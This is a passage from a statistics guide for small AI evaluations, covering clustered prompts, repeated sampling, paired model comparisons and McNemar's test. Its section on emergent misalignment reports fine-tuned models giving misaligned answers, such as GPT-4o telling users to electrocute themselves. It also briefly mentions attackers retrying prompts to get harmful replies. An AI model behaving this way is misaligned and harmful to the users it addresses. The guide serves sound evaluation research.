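In *How Many Sources, Not Just How Many Problems*, Qiu (2026) measured how much clustering worsens score estimates when the number of problems stays the same. Qiu used GSM-Symbolic, a benchmark that generates many variants of grade-school mathematics problems from templates. A small mathematics model, Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B-Instruct, answered 20 variants of each of 250 templates, with 64 answers per variant. Qiu then repeatedly drew sets of 100 problems with the same mix of difficulty but from different numbers of templates, using 16 answers per problem. The model's score on the full pool served as the true value.

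| Templates × variants | Standard deviation of the score (points) | Coverage of ordinary 95% intervals | Coverage of template bootstrap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 × 1 | 2.7 | 99% | 98% |
| 50 × 2 | 3.9 | 92% | 97% |
| 20 × 5 | 6.6 | 69% | 93% |
| 10 × 10 | 9.2 | 51% | 85% |

The ordinary intervals were about 13.5 points wide in every row because their formula doesn't account for templates. With 10 templates, they missed the true score about half the time. The template bootstrap did better, but with so few templates it still missed 15% of the time instead of the intended 5%.

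The increase from 2.7 to 9.2 points somewhat exaggerates the effect of clustering. The sets of 100 templates included a large share of the templates available, so their scores varied less than they would have with an unlimited supply. This also explains their 99% coverage. For an unlimited supply, Qiu's figures imply that using 10 templates multiplies the standard error by about 2.8, not 3.5.

Qiu's remedy is to estimate ρ from other data. A pilot on templates from 15 of the original questions gave a median ρ of 0.74. Multiplying the width of the ordinary intervals by the square root of the design effect raised their coverage to between 93% and 98% on problems from the other 85 questions. The pilot took 2,560 model calls, more than the 1,600 needed for one evaluation of 100 problems, so it is only worth running if a team will reuse the result. Smaller pilots were less reliable. With six questions,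 predictions of how much the score's spread would grow ranged from 38% too low to 20% too high.

The remedy worked less well for pass@16, the chance that at least one of 16 attempts is correct. Coverage was only 85% with 20 templates and 76% with 10. Qiu advises labelling such intervals as uncalibrated.

Clustering was much weaker on SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 programming tasks from 12 Python repositories. Qiu used the published results of 129 AI systems and found a median ρ of about 0.035 between tasks from the same repository, which fell to 0.012 after adjusting for differences in difficulty. Broad subject categories can matter even less. *Resolution Diagnostics for Paired LLM Evaluation* (2026) reports that the median ρ for differences between models was 0.001 across the subjects of a general-knowledge test.

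A small ρ still matters when clusters are large. Forty SWE-bench tasks from two repositories gave about as much information as 26 tasks drawn at random. When all 40 came from one repository, ordinary intervals covered the true score 83% of the time, and intervals from the repository bootstrap never covered it. Intervals widened using a ρ from earlier systems' results covered it 94% to 95% of the time. Results from three earlier systems were nearly as good for planning as results from ten, so teams that test on a public benchmark can often get a usable ρ from existing results.

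Qiu also warns that a good fit to the design-effect formula doesn't prove that items share a source. MATH-500, a set of mathematics problems, has no templates, so Qiu grouped its problems by subject and difficulty. When each draw took whole groups, the formula predicted the extra spread fairly well (a factor of 3.14, against a measured 2.87), and the correction raised coverage from 58% to 95%. But the extra spread came from changes in the mix of easy and hard problems between draws. Once Qiu fixed the mix, ordinary intervals covered the true score 99% of the time. A team should fix the proportions of each difficulty and topic before estimating ρ, and should estimate it only for sources that could have been different.

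These results are strong evidence that ordinary intervals can fail badly on templated sets. However, the value 0.74 can't be assumed to hold for other models or tasks, because it comes from one small model on one kind of mathematics problem, and ρ varied about tenfold between systems on SWE-bench. In the worked example, fine-tuning could change ρ as well as the rate of harmful replies.

### Bayesian models of clustered scores

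When there are only a few clusters, a Bayesian model can use a prior to supply the missing information. Bowyer and colleagues propose a beta-binomial model in which each cluster has its own rate, drawn from Beta(dθ, d(1 − θ)). The overall rate θ has a uniform prior, and d controls how similar the clusters are. The intraclass correlation ρ in this model is 1/(d + 1), so ρ = 0.2 corresponds to d = 4.

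The calculation takes about 20 lines of Python. The program draws 10,000 pairs of θ and d from their priors and weights each pair by the probability it gives to the observed counts across all clusters. It then resamples the values of θ in proportion to those weights. The middle 95% of the resampled values is the credible interval.

Bowyer and colleagues tested this model on simulated clustered data with 3 to 100 items. Only the beta-binomial intervals had close to nominal coverage at every size. The ordinary, bootstrap and clustered intervals had too little coverage on the smaller sets. The beta-binomial intervals also stayed close to nominal coverage when the true overall rates came from distributions other than the uniform prior.

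The experiment is less decisive about how strongly items cluster. Every version drew d from Gamma(1, 1), the same prior the model uses. That prior favors strong clustering, with a 98% probability that ρ exceeds 0.2. If variants are nearly independent, the model's intervals could be too wide, a case the experiment did not test separately. Bowyer and colleagues say they know of no readily available non-Bayesian methods designed for such data. Qiu lists several small-sample corrections, including the wild cluster bootstrap, but these also depend on the clusters in the sample.

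The UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests AI models, has developed a more general approach. Luettgau, Coppock and colleagues (2025), in *HiBayES*, fit hierarchical models, which can include several levels at once, such as items within subdomains within domains. For the worked example, a simple version would be:

- harmful replies to template t ~ Binomial(5, pₜ)
- log-odds of pₜ ~ Normal(μ, σ)

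Here μ is the average across templates and σ is the spread between them. The model estimates μ, σ and the 16 template rates together. It pulls each template's estimate towards the average, more strongly for templates with few replies. This adjustment, called partial pooling, prevents a template with three harmful replies out of five from counting as firm evidence of a 60% rate.

In their first example, Claude 3.5 Sonnet scored 47% on 1,257 coding items and 84% on 6,768 reasoning items. A plain average of all the items would be about 78%, because most of them test reasoning. The hierarchical model's estimate of overall performance was midway between the two domain scores, with a wide interval. This is sensible if the claim is about ability across domains in general, because two domains provide little evidence about others.

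The example's prior would be a poor choice for a small templated set. It puts σ at around 0.1, so that most domains differ by only a few percentage points, and 80 items are too few to outweigh it, though thousands could. The ρ of 0.2 in the worked example requires a σ of roughly 1. A model with this prior would therefore treat the templates as nearly identical and give an interval almost as narrow as the ordinary one. Bowyer and colleagues' prior errs in the opposite direction. Luettgau and colleagues recommend simulating data from the prior before fitting the model, which would reveal either problem. With only 16 templates, reporting the interval under more than one prior is also worthwhile.

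They also treat two models as equivalent if the narrower credible interval lies entirely inside the wider one. A small test can produce an interval wide enough to contain almost any narrower one, so using this rule can mean treating a lack of data as evidence of equality.

*Why Hierarchical Structure Matters for Uncertainty Quantification in Agentic AI Evaluation*, a 2026 comparison, found that as the amount of data varied, hierarchical estimates of the effect of extra reasoning changed only a quarter as much as cluster-bootstrap estimates. Its models are part of the HiBayES software package, so this is not an independent test. Partial pooling is also designed to make estimates more stable, but stable estimates can still be wrong. The UK AI Security Institute says on its *HiBayES* web page that the method allows reliable evaluation with smaller datasets. That is plausible when related tests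 provide extra information, but no model can make up for scenarios missing from the tests.

For a set with 15 or more templates of similar size, Miller's formula with a t multiplier is a reasonable default. With fewer templates, the team needs outside information, either a ρ from earlier results or a prior it can defend.

### Finding the clusters

Templates are easy to label when a team wrote them itself. Labeling is harder when a language model wrote the prompts from a few seed examples or paraphrased existing ones. It is best to save the seed with every prompt during generation. A paraphrase of a paraphrase belongs to the original seed's cluster.

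GSM-Symbolic's 250 templates come from only 100 original questions, some of which appear at three levels of difficulty. Qiu first separated the pilot from the test data by template, so most of the pilot's questions also appeared in the test data at another difficulty level. When Qiu separated the data by original question instead, the results for average accuracy hardly changed, but the overlap had made the correction for pass@16 look better than it was.

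If nobody recorded the seeds, a program can group prompts by meaning. *Correcting Prompt Dependence in LLM Benchmarks* (2025) did this with embeddings, lists of numbers that are close together for similar texts. It then fitted a hierarchical model to the groups and found dependence between prompts in widely used benchmarks. It took the number of groups as the effective number of independent prompts, which is the most pessimistic case in the table of ρ values above. Similarly worded prompts can also have different outcomes, since a small change can turn a request that a model refuses into one it answers. It is therefore better to treat the groups as candidate clusters and estimate ρ from the scores.

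Grouping prompts by meaning cannot reveal a source that all of them share. If a model wrote all 80 from a single instruction, they may reflect the same narrow idea of what a dangerous request looks like. The whole set is then one cluster, and its scores can't be used to estimate how much the results would change with another set. Using seed prompts from several people or from real user requests reduces this problem.

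### More templates or more variants

With k templates, the variance of the rate cannot fall below ρp(1 − p)/k, however many variants the team adds. If ρ is 0.2, even unlimited variants of 16 templates would give only as much precision as 80 unrelated prompts. The table compares some ways to extend or rearrange the baseline test.

| Templates × variants | Prompts | Effective sample size | Standard error (points) |
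|---|---|---|---|
| 16 × 5 | 80 | 44 | 6.9 |
| 16 × 10 | 160 | 57 | 6.1 |
| 32 × 5 | 160 | 89 | 4.9 |
| 40 × 2 | 80 | 67 | 5.6 |
| 80 × 1 | 80 | 80 | 5.1 |

Forty templates with two variants each give a more precise result than 16 templates with ten variants each, using half as many prompts. The advantage grows with ρ. At GSM-Symbolic's ρ of 0.74, Qiu calculates that going from 5 to 10 variants per template reduces the standard deviation by about 2%.

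Variants take less work to write than templates, and two variants of each template are enough to estimate ρ, which is impossible with only one prompt per template. In the worked example, a team that can write only 80 prompts would do well to choose the 40 × 2 design, even though its standard error is half a point higher than with 80 separate scenarios.

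## Asking the same question many times

A language model can answer the same prompt repeatedly with no memory of its earlier replies, so a team can collect more data without writing more prompts. In the worked example, asking the baseline model each of the 80 prompts ten times would give 800 replies. These would measure the model's behaviour on those 80 prompts more precisely, but would not show how the rate might have differed with a different set of 80 prompts.

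### Splitting the variance

Let xᵢ be the probability that the model gives a harmful reply to item i. As with any yes-or-no score, the variance of a single reply around xᵢ is xᵢ(1 − xᵢ). The probabilities also differ between items, with variance Var(x) around the overall rate p. For an item drawn at random and answered once, the two parts add up to the total:

p(1 − p) = Var(x) + average of xᵢ(1 − xᵢ)

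This holds because the average of xᵢ² is p² + Var(x), so the average of xᵢ(1 − xᵢ) is p(1 − p) − Var(x). Var(x) is the data variance, and the average of xᵢ(1 − xᵢ) is the prediction variance. Their sum is p(1 − p), the variance in the textbook formula, so an interval computed from one answer per item already allows for both.

Suppose the model now answers each item K times, and the item's score is the average of those answers. Averaging divides the prediction variance by K but does nothing to the differences between items. With n unrelated items,

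standard error = √((data variance + prediction variance / K) / n)

Miller considers a case where the xᵢ are spread evenly between 0 and 1. The data variance is then 1/12, the prediction variance is 1/6, and the total is 1/4. Two answers per item reduce the total to 1/12 + 1/12 = 1/6, a cut of one third. Four answers cut it by half, and six by five ninths. No number of answers can cut it by more than two thirds, because the data variance remains. Miller advises raising K until the prediction variance divided by K is much smaller than the data variance, since further answers then have little effect.

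A team can estimate both parts of the variance by running its test twice. With two yes-or-no answers per item, the prediction variance is half the share of items on which the answers disagree. Suppose the baseline model's outcome changes on 17 of the 80 prompts in the second run, while its overall rate stays at 30%. The prediction variance is then 17/160, or about 0.106. The total variance is 0.30 × 0.70 = 0.21, which leaves about 0.104 for the data variance. If the prompts were unrelated, the standard error would fall from 5.1 points with one answer per prompt to 4.4 with two and 4.0 with five, and could never fall below 3.6. Because the prompts come from 16 templates, the actual standard errors are larger. With ρ at 0.2, even unlimited answers would reduce the standard error only from 6.9 to 5.8 points.

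With more than two answers per question, the variance of the items' average scores overestimates the data variance, because each average still contains some prediction noise. Wang corrects for this by subtracting the prediction variance divided by K, the number of answers per question. The correction matters most when comparing two similar models, because the data variance of their score differences can be very small. In a test with five answers per question on MATH-500, Wang's uncorrected estimates of this variance were typically off by about 70%, even with 2,000 resampled questions.

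Some researchers instead run the whole test several times and report the standard deviation of the final scores. Because every run uses the same items, this measures only prediction noise, and Wang considers it wrong to base confidence intervals on it. It also measures that noise imprecisely. In Wang's example of five runs on 100 questions, an estimate from the five final scores has about 500 times the variance of one that uses the individual answers.

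### Temperature and next-token probabilities

Sampling temperature controls how much randomness a model uses when it picks each token, which is a word or part of a word. At temperature zero it always picks the most probable token, so repeated answers are nearly identical. Miller advises against using temperature zero to remove prediction noise unless the aim is to study the model at that temperature.

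Miller's example is a true-or-false test in which the model answers with one token. At the normal temperature of 1, its chance of being right is spread evenly between 0 and 1 across questions, as before. At temperature zero, every chance above one half becomes 1 and every chance below it becomes 0. The prediction variance disappears, but the data variance triples from 1/12 to 1/4. The total variance is the same as with one answer per question at temperature 1, but averaging repeated answers to the same question can no longer reduce it.

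Wang found much the same on CRUXEval, a test of reasoning about code. For differences between models, prediction noise was larger than data noise at a temperature of 0.8 but smaller at 0.2. Total noise was similar at both temperatures.

Lowering the temperature can also change the rate being measured. This is a particular problem for safety tests, because a harmful reply that a model gives one time in ten at its usual temperature may never appear at temperature zero, even though users would still encounter it.

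Using next-token probabilities, where they are available, removes prediction noise. If a multiple-choice prompt makes the model answer in its first token, the evaluator can record the probability of the correct token instead of sampling an answer. That probability is xᵢ itself, so one calculation gives the same result as averaging unlimited sampled answers. In the uniform case, this removes two thirds of the variance. The method doesn't work when the model reasons before answering or when a grader has to read a free-form reply. Most alignment tests are of one of these types, so they have to rely on repeated answers.

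### Answers are not items

The most common mistake in small projects is to use the total number of answers as the sample size. Suppose a team asks a fine-tuned model eight open-ended questions 100 times each, and the rates of misaligned answers are 2%, 5%, 5%, 10%, 15%, 20%, 43% and 60%. The average is 20%. If the 800 answers were independent, the standard error would be √(0.2 × 0.8/800), or 1.4 percentage points.

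Answers to the same question form a cluster, like variants of a template, so they are not independent. For a claim about questions of this kind, the sample is the eight per-question rates. Their standard deviation is 20.8 points, and dividing by √8 gives a standard error of 7.4 points. With eight questions the t multiplier is 2.36, so the 95% interval extends about 17 points either way.

| Calculation | Standard error (points) | 95% interval |
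|---|---|---|
| These eight questions only | 1.2 | 17.6% to 22.4% |
| 800 answers treated as independent | 1.4 | 17.2% to 22.8% |
| Questions of this kind | 7.4 | 2.6% to 37.4% |

The first row uses only the prediction variance because the questions stay the same. The pooled figure of 1.4 is close to that row's result, so it is a reasonable, slightly cautious estimate of how much the average would change if the team put the same eight questions to the same model again. But a reader who sees "20% ± 3%, n = 800" will probably take it as an estimate of how often the model is misaligned in general. Leaving out the question with the 60% rate would have lowered the average to 14.3%, well outside the pooled interval.

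For the broader claim, the 800 answers provide about as much information as 30 different questions asked once each. The repeated answers mostly made the results for these particular questions more precise, which adds little support for the broader claim. With 10 answers per question instead of 100, the standard error for that claim would have been about 8.2 points instead of 7.4.

Even the wide interval is approximate, because the t formula assumes a roughly bell-shaped spread and these rates are lopsided. The formula also assumes that the team drew its eight questions at random, rather than choosing them because they had produced striking answers before.

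### The emergent-misalignment questions

Researchers studying emergent misalignment often ask a few questions many times. The term refers to misbehaviour on unrelated prompts after fine-tuning on a narrow task. *Not All Misalignment Is Alike* (Domingues, Akhtar and colleagues, 2026) credits the discovery to Betley and colleagues, who trained OpenAI's GPT-4o on insecure code and found that it told users to electrocute themselves, among other things. Later studies typically summarise a fine-tuned model by the share of its answers judged misaligned on eight of Betley and colleagues' questions, or on an extended set of 56. One of their prompts asks what the model would do as ruler of the world.

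Gupta, Nutter and colleagues (2026), in *Anthropomorphic Misalignment Research Needs Stronger Evidence*, object that many of these studies use about 50 questions and some fewer than 10, which they say undermines any claim beyond those questions. One of their own experiments has the same limitation, since it used only eight prompts, each asked 150 times. They gave these prompts to a small Llama model fine-tuned on unpopular aesthetic preferences and judged 54 of its 918 coherent answers (5.9%) misaligned.

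Treating those 918 answers as independent gives a Wilson interval of 4.5% to 7.6%. The uncertainty for other prompts of the same kind depends on how the 54 misaligned answers were distributed among the eight prompts, which the pooled rate doesn't show. If they all came from one prompt, the standard error would be about 5.9 points, as large as the rate itself. The pooled count is enough to show that harmless training data can also produce some misaligned answers, which was the experiment's purpose, but it would be weak evidence that one dataset produces more misalignment than another.

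The same distinction came up in the discussion of a class project by Hao and Andrews (2026), *We need a better way to evaluate emergent misalignment*. A commenter who had worked on the original paper argued that a single question can establish that emergent misalignment exists, provided the question is far from the training data and the answers are clearly misaligned, but accepted that quantitative claims need more. Another participant pointed out that selected questions can inflate the rate, and that readers who see "10% misaligned" may picture a broadly misaligned model when the behaviour is confined to a few topics. Publishing the rate for each question takes little effort, shows readers where the behaviour occurs, and lets them compute the wider interval.

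Several later studies used more questions:

| Study | Questions | Answers to each |
|---|---|---|
| Hao and Andrews | 48 | 15 |
| *Do Emergent Misalignment Models Share a Circuit?* | 168 | 8 |
| Domingues and colleagues | 3,202 | 10 for free-form prompts |

Hao and Andrews used 48 questions that Betley and colleagues had pre-registered (fixed in advance), and moved the eight selected ones to an appendix. They describe their error bars as 95% bootstrap intervals, which account for the choice of questions only if the bootstrap resampled whole questions. *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues at OpenAI, 2025) used 44 of Betley and colleagues' prompts and plotted three training seeds for each fine-tuned model, which gives some idea of how much the result varies between training runs.

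*Do Emergent Misalignment Models Share a Circuit?* (2026) reports pooled rates, such as 360 misaligned answers out of 1,344 (26.8%) for a model trained on medical data. The standard error would be 1.2 points if all 1,344 answers were independent, and 3.4 points if all answers to the same prompt had the same outcome. If half the variance lay between prompts, it would be about 2.6 points. Treating the answers as independent still understates the standard error, but by much less than it does with eight questions.

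Domingues and colleagues compute their intervals by resampling items, which is appropriate for claims about new items. They note that the intervals leave out variation between training runs, because they trained each model only once on each dataset. Across 104 combinations of model and training data, the rate on the eight questions had a correlation of 0.84 with their broader measure of misalignment, so the rate is a fair guide to overall severity. But models trained on insecure code averaged 0.00 on the eight questions, even though their discriminatory behaviour on the larger set had increased by 18% of the maximum possible increase. Asking the eight questions more times would have made the estimate of that rate more precise, but it would not have revealed the discrimination.

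### How large each kind of noise is

Repeated answers help more when prediction variance is large relative to data variance. Wang, a researcher at Meta, measured both for differences between models, using more than 100,000 pairs of models across many tests. At temperatures from 0.7 to 1, prediction noise was usually larger than data noise. On MATH-500, with about 1,000 answers to each question, the standard error from prediction noise was typically more than twice that from data noise.

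Prediction noise matters more when comparing two models than when measuring one model's success rate. The same items tend to be hard for both models, so subtracting their scores item by item cancels much of the data noise. The random variation in one model's answers is unrelated to the variation in the other's, so the prediction noise adds up. For a single model, Wang finds that success probabilities roughly follow a U-shaped distribution, with many items near 0% or 100%. This distribution implies equal data and prediction variance, as in the 17-prompt example above.

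Wang's clearest demonstration compares two training runs, started from the same checkpoint (a saved copy of the model), on the 500 tasks of SWE-bench Verified. With one answer per task, the runs differed by 1.7 standard errors, below the usual threshold of 1.96. Averaging each task's results over five consecutive checkpoints raised this to 3.5. Wang puts the data standard error here at about one sixth of the prediction standard error. By the formula above, five answers per task should multiply the ratio of the difference to its standard error by about 2.1, close to the observed increase. The data noise was this small because the two models were nearly the same, so averaging would help less when comparing unrelated models. The averaged result also describes a stretch of training instead of a single saved model.

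All of Wang's data come from tests of correctness, and the analysis doesn't adjust for clusters. The ratio between the two kinds of noise could be different for rates of harmful behaviour. A team running an alignment test should therefore measure its own ratio, which takes only a second answer to each prompt.

Wang also warns that an average over many answers isn't always the right measure of a model. Suppose one model is right 60% of the time on every question and another 90%. If users can take a majority vote over many answers, both approach 100%. Or suppose model A is right 10% of the time on every question, while model B is always right on half the questions and always wrong on the rest. B has the higher average, 50% against 10%, but if a reliable checker can pick out correct answers, A eventually solves every question and B only half. Similarly, if an attacker can retry a prompt until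 it produces a harmful reply, a model with a low rate of harmful replies on every prompt may be worse than one with a high rate on only a few.

The third caution is that averaging over many answers can make a trivial difference statistically significant. With enough answers, a model that is right 61% of the time on each of 100 questions differs significantly from one that is right 60% of the time. A team therefore needs a separate standard for how large a difference must be to matter.

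### More items or more answers

If a new item takes no more time or money than another answer to an old one, adding new items is always better for estimating an average rate. With a fixed total of n × K answers, the variance is (K × data variance + prediction variance)/(n × K), which grows with K. The table uses the variances from the eight-question example to compare different ways of dividing 800 answers.

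| Questions × answers | Standard error (points) |
|---|---|
| 8 × 100 | 7.4 |
| 40 × 20 | 3.5 |
| 160 × 5 | 2.0 |
| 400 × 2 | 1.6 |
| 800 × 1 | 1.4 |

Experiments mostly support adding items over measuring the same items repeatedly. *Finding Replicable Human Evaluations via Stable Ranking Probability* (2024) found that studies with one human rating per document gave consistently more stable rankings than studies with two ratings on half as many documents. Messing (2026), in *Hidden Measurement Error in LLM Pipelines Distorts Annotation, Evaluation, and Benchmarking*, divided a budget of model calls among items, rewordings of the prompt and repeats. On MMLU, items accounted for about 80% of the variance, so the best plan was to use all the available items before adding rewordings.

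*How Many Ratings per Item are Necessary for Reliable Significance Testing?* (2024) reaches the opposite conclusion, that as many as 100 responses per item can make a comparison more reproducible for the same total number of responses. The formula rules this out for the plain average of independent answers. But the paper tests several metrics, and a metric that depends on the spread of responses within each item could well need many responses per item.

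In practice, a good new item usually costs much more than another answer, because someone has to write and check it. Multiplying the variance by the total cost and finding the K that makes the product smallest gives

K = √((prediction variance / data variance) × (cost of an item / cost of an answer))

where the cost of an answer includes grading it. If the two variances are equal and an item costs as much as 25 answers, the best K is 5. With the eight-question variances, whose ratio is about 2.9, it is 8 or 9. For a comparison of two models, both variances should be those of the difference, which usually makes K larger. *Agentic RAG Evaluation* (2026) traces cost-based rules of this kind to generalizability theory, a branch of measurement statistics, and cites evidence that their predictions are sensitive to the pilot data behind them. The result is best treated as a rough guide.

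When a team can't add items, it should collect more answers to each item until the prediction variance divided by K is about a tenth of the data variance. Beyond that point, even unlimited answers would reduce the standard error by less than 5%. When it can add items, it should start with two answers to each, use them to estimate the ratio of the two variances, and use the rest of the budget for new items unless the formula gives a K well above 2.

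## Comparing two models on the same items

The drop of 12.5 points in the worked example could be chance, but the overlap between the two models' Wilson intervals is a poor reason to think so.

### Why overlapping error bars do not settle it

Suppose two models are tested on separate sets of items, and each rate has a standard error of 5 points. Each 95% bar extends 9.8 points either way, so the bars overlap until the rates are 19.6 points apart. But the standard error of the difference is only √(5² + 5²), or 7.1 points, because two independent errors are rarely both large and in opposite directions. A difference between 13.9 and 19.6 points is therefore significant even though the bars overlap.

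Bars that show one standard error mislead in the other direction, because they stop overlapping once the gap exceeds 10 points, where the p-value is still about 0.16.

The check is even less useful when both models answered the same items, because the error bars don't show whether the models failed on the same ones. Suppose all 14 of the changed model's harmful replies were to prompts on which the baseline was also harmful. The change would then have removed ten harmful replies and added none, giving a p-value of 0.002. If the two models had instead given harmful replies to entirely different prompts, the error bars would look the same, but the change would have removed 24 harmful replies and added 14, giving a p-value of 0.14.

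Arawjo shows how little error bars can help on a tiny test. A small model sorted 120 support tickets under eight prompts, and Arawjo repeatedly drew 20 of the tickets. The highest-scoring prompt in a draw was sub-optimal 43% of the time, and standard-error bars separated in only 0.1% of the draws. The main problem was the small number of tickets. Even a suitable paired method, corrected for the number of comparisons, ruled out the worst prompt in only 3% of the draws.

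### Unpaired and paired standard errors

The unpaired standard error of a difference combines the standard errors of the two rates:

unpaired standard error = √(SE_A² + SE_B²)

In the worked example, the two standard errors are 5.1 and 4.2 points, which gives a standard error of 6.7 points for the difference. The 95% interval for the drop runs from −0.5 to 25.5 points, so it just includes zero. Miller points out that an analyst can use this formula on two published scores even if the models answered different random subsets of the questions.

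When both models answered the same items, an analyst can estimate the difference between them more precisely by subtracting their scores item by item. A prompt scores +1 if only the baseline was harmful, −1 if only the changed model was, and 0 if they had the same outcome. In the example, 16 prompts score +1, 6 score −1 and 58 score 0, so the average is 0.125, or 12.5 points. The paired standard error is the standard deviation of these differences divided by √n. Their variance is 22/80 − 0.125², or 0.259, so the standard error is √(0.259/80), or 5.7 points. The interval runs from 1.3 to 23.7 points and excludes zero.

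The gain comes from the covariance between the two models' scores:

variance of the difference = variance of A + variance of B − 2 × covariance

For yes-or-no scores, the covariance is the share of items on which both models are harmful minus the share expected if their outcomes were unrelated. Both were harmful on 8 of the 80 prompts, or 10%, and the expected share is 30% × 17.5%, or 5.25%, so the covariance is 0.0475. Subtracting twice that from the unpaired total of 0.354 gives 0.259 again.

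If the two models' scores have equal variances, pairing removes a proportion of the variance equal to their correlation. The correlation here is 0.27, and pairing removes 27% of the variance. Miller's example uses a correlation of 0.5 and reports a reduction of one third, from 1/6 to 1/9. This appears to be a slip, since the formula gives a reduction of one half, from 1/6 to 1/12.

The covariance depends only on how far the same items are hard for both models, because prediction noise is unrelated between them. Averaging over repeated answers reduces that noise, which strengthens the correlation and makes pairing more useful. Miller expects positive correlations even between unrelated models, but two safety methods that fail on different kinds of request could be negatively correlated. The paired interval would then be wider than the unpaired one, but it would still be the correct one to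 use.

Miller suggests publishing the difference, its standard error, its 95% interval and the correlation for each pair of models. A reader can then check the result with

paired standard error = √(SE_A² + SE_B² − 2 × correlation × SE_A × SE_B)

This check shows an inconsistency in Miller's hypothetical results for HumanEval, a set of 164 programming tasks. Standard errors of 3.2 and 3.0 points and a correlation of 0.64 give a paired standard error of 2.6 points, but the table lists 2.1. The 3.1-point difference between the models isn't significant with either figure.

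### How much pairing helps on real benchmarks

Wang estimated how far apart two typical models' HumanEval scores must be for the p-value to fall below 0.05. The figures are for models that solve about half the tasks. "Averaged" means that each model's score on a task is an average over many answers.

| Comparison | Standard error of the difference (points) | Difference needed (points) |
|---|---|---|
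| Unpaired | 6 | 11 |
| Unpaired, averaged | 4 | 8 |
| Paired | 4 | 8 |
| Paired, averaged | 1–2 | 2–4 |

Pairing or averaging alone reduces the required difference by about three points here, but together they reduce it by seven points or more, because each removes noise that the other leaves. Wang notes that the technical report on Llama 3 gives unpaired intervals of around ±7 points for tests of this kind. Two models would have to differ by about 10 points for that method to distinguish them, and many of the differences in the report are smaller.

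Wang found that, across many benchmarks, the variance of the paired difference is close to p(1 − p), where p is one model's rate. The standard error of the difference is therefore about the same as that of a single model's rate, so a reader can estimate it from a published score without item-level data.

Wang explains this rule of thumb by assuming that two similar models have the same probability u of solving a given item, and that u varies across items according to a Beta(p, 1 − p) distribution, which has the U shape described earlier. The average of u(1 − u) is then p(1 − p)/2. Since the two models answer independently, their prediction variances add up to p(1 − p), and their difference has no data variance because u is the same for both. The implied correlation between the models' scores is 0.5.

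In the worked example, the rule gives a standard error of 5.1 points based on the baseline's rate, but the actual figure is 5.7. The estimate is slightly too low because the two models agree less than Wang's typical pair. The rule also fails on multiple-choice tests when models are close to guessing, because the noise is then nearer to that of unrelated models. It comes from tests of correctness, so it is only a rough guide for safety tests. The rule is useful for judging someone else's published scores, but a team with its own item-level results should calculate the paired standard error directly.

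### McNemar's test

McNemar's test is the standard significance test for paired yes-or-no outcomes. It uses only the discordant pairs, the items on which the two models' outcomes differ. The worked example's table of joint outcomes has 22 such prompts, which split 16 to 6 in favour of the changed model. If the two models have the same true rate, a discordant pair is equally likely to favour either model. The test therefore calculates the probability that 22 tosses of a fair coin would split at least as unevenly as 16 to 6.

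The exact version adds up the binomial probabilities of 0 to 6 heads and doubles the total to include equally uneven splits in the other direction. This gives a p-value of 0.052, just above the usual threshold of 0.05.

The exact test is stricter than it needs to be, because only certain splits are possible. With 22 discordant pairs, a split must be at least 17 to 5 to be significant. Two equally good models produce such a split only 1.7% of the time, well below the 5% the test is meant to allow. The mid-p version corrects for this by counting only half the probability of the observed split, which gives a p-value of 0.035 for the worked example. Its false positive rate is much closer to 5% but can slightly exceed it. With 22 discordant pairs, the rate is 5.2%.

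The exact test can't give a p-value below 0.05 with fewer than six discordant pairs. If all five discordant pairs go the same way, the p-value is 2 × (1/2)⁵, or 0.0625. With six it is 0.031. The mid-p version needs at least five. These minimums matter when a behaviour is rare. If a baseline gives five harmful replies in 80, even a model that gives none can't differ significantly from it under the exact test, and a team can work this out before training.

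In Arawjo's simulations of yes-or-no data with no true difference, the exact test gave false positives 1.0% of the time on average and the mid-p test 1.9%. When there was a difference, the exact test detected it 28% of the time and the mid-p test 33%. The mid-p test's worst false-positive rate was 7.7% on synthetic data and 8.7% on real benchmark results. Those maxima are partly simulation noise, since each comes from 300 simulated data sets. For example, the exact test's true false-positive rate can't exceed 5%, but its worst measured rate on the real data was 6.3%. Arawjo recommends the mid-p test, and its extra power makes it the better default unless a strict limit on false positives is essential.

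Wang shows that for yes-or-no scores, McNemar's test and the paired standard error are nearly the same calculation. With many discordant pairs, the coin-toss test reduces to dividing the difference between the two counts by the square root of their sum. Here that gives 10/√22, or 2.13, and a p-value of 0.033. The paired standard error gives 2.20 and a p-value of 0.028. The results differ slightly because the coin-toss test calculates the variance as if the models were equal, while the paired standard error uses the observed difference.

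### Intervals for small paired sets

McNemar's test doesn't show how large the difference might be, so a team also needs an interval. The paired formula above has the same faults on small sets as the textbook interval for one rate. For example, if the two models agree on all 20 items, the formula gives an interval of zero width.

Bowyer and colleagues tested several alternatives on simulated pairs of models with 3, 10, 30 and 100 items. They drew each model's true rate uniformly from 0% to 100% and drew the correlation from a distribution that favoured positive values. For each item, they generated two correlated values from normal distributions, one for each model, and counted a model as correct if its value was above zero. The paired formula, the bootstrap and the other non-Bayesian methods they tried all had coverage far below the nominal level on the smaller sets.

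They recommend a Bayesian method based on the same statistical model. It uses the weighting procedure from their method for clustered scores, here with 10,000 random combinations of the two rates and the correlation. They consider an unpaired version a reasonable, simpler alternative. It draws each model's rate from its own Beta distribution and subtracts one from the other. For the worked example, this gives an interval of about −1 to 25 points and a 97% probability that the baseline's true rate is higher.

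The simulation's choice of distributions favours the Bayesian method, as it did in the test of single rates. Arawjo's comparison is a tougher test because it covers a wide range of rates and correlations, including very lopsided cases where almost all the discordant pairs favour the same model, and adds a non-Bayesian method, the Bonett-Price interval.

The Bonett-Price interval adds one to each of the two discordant counts and two to the number of items, then applies the paired formula. For the worked example, the counts become 17 and 7 out of 82, and the interval runs from 0.8 to 23.6 points. The added pairs prevent it from having zero width. Arawjo's results for nominal 95% intervals were:

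| Method | Average coverage | Worst case | With 15 items | With 100 items |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Percentile bootstrap | 78.1% | 1.0% | 62.9% | 88.6% |
| Bayesian, paired | 97.4% | 89.0% | 98.6% | 95.7% |
| Bonett-Price | 97.9% | 91.7% | 99.2% | 96.7% |

The lopsided cases account for much of the bootstrap's failure. On samples from real benchmarks, its coverage rose from 83.0% with 15 items to 95.5% with 100 items.

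Arawjo prefers the Bonett-Price interval to the Bayesian one because it has better worst-case coverage and a lower rate of false positives, but neither advantage is very convincing. With 300 simulated data sets per case, each worst-case figure has a standard error of nearly two percentage points, so the gap of 2.7 points could easily be chance. The false-positive rates were 1.2% for the Bonett-Price interval and 2.3% for the Bayesian one, both well below 5%, and the Bonett-Price interval detected fewer real differences (20% against 24%).

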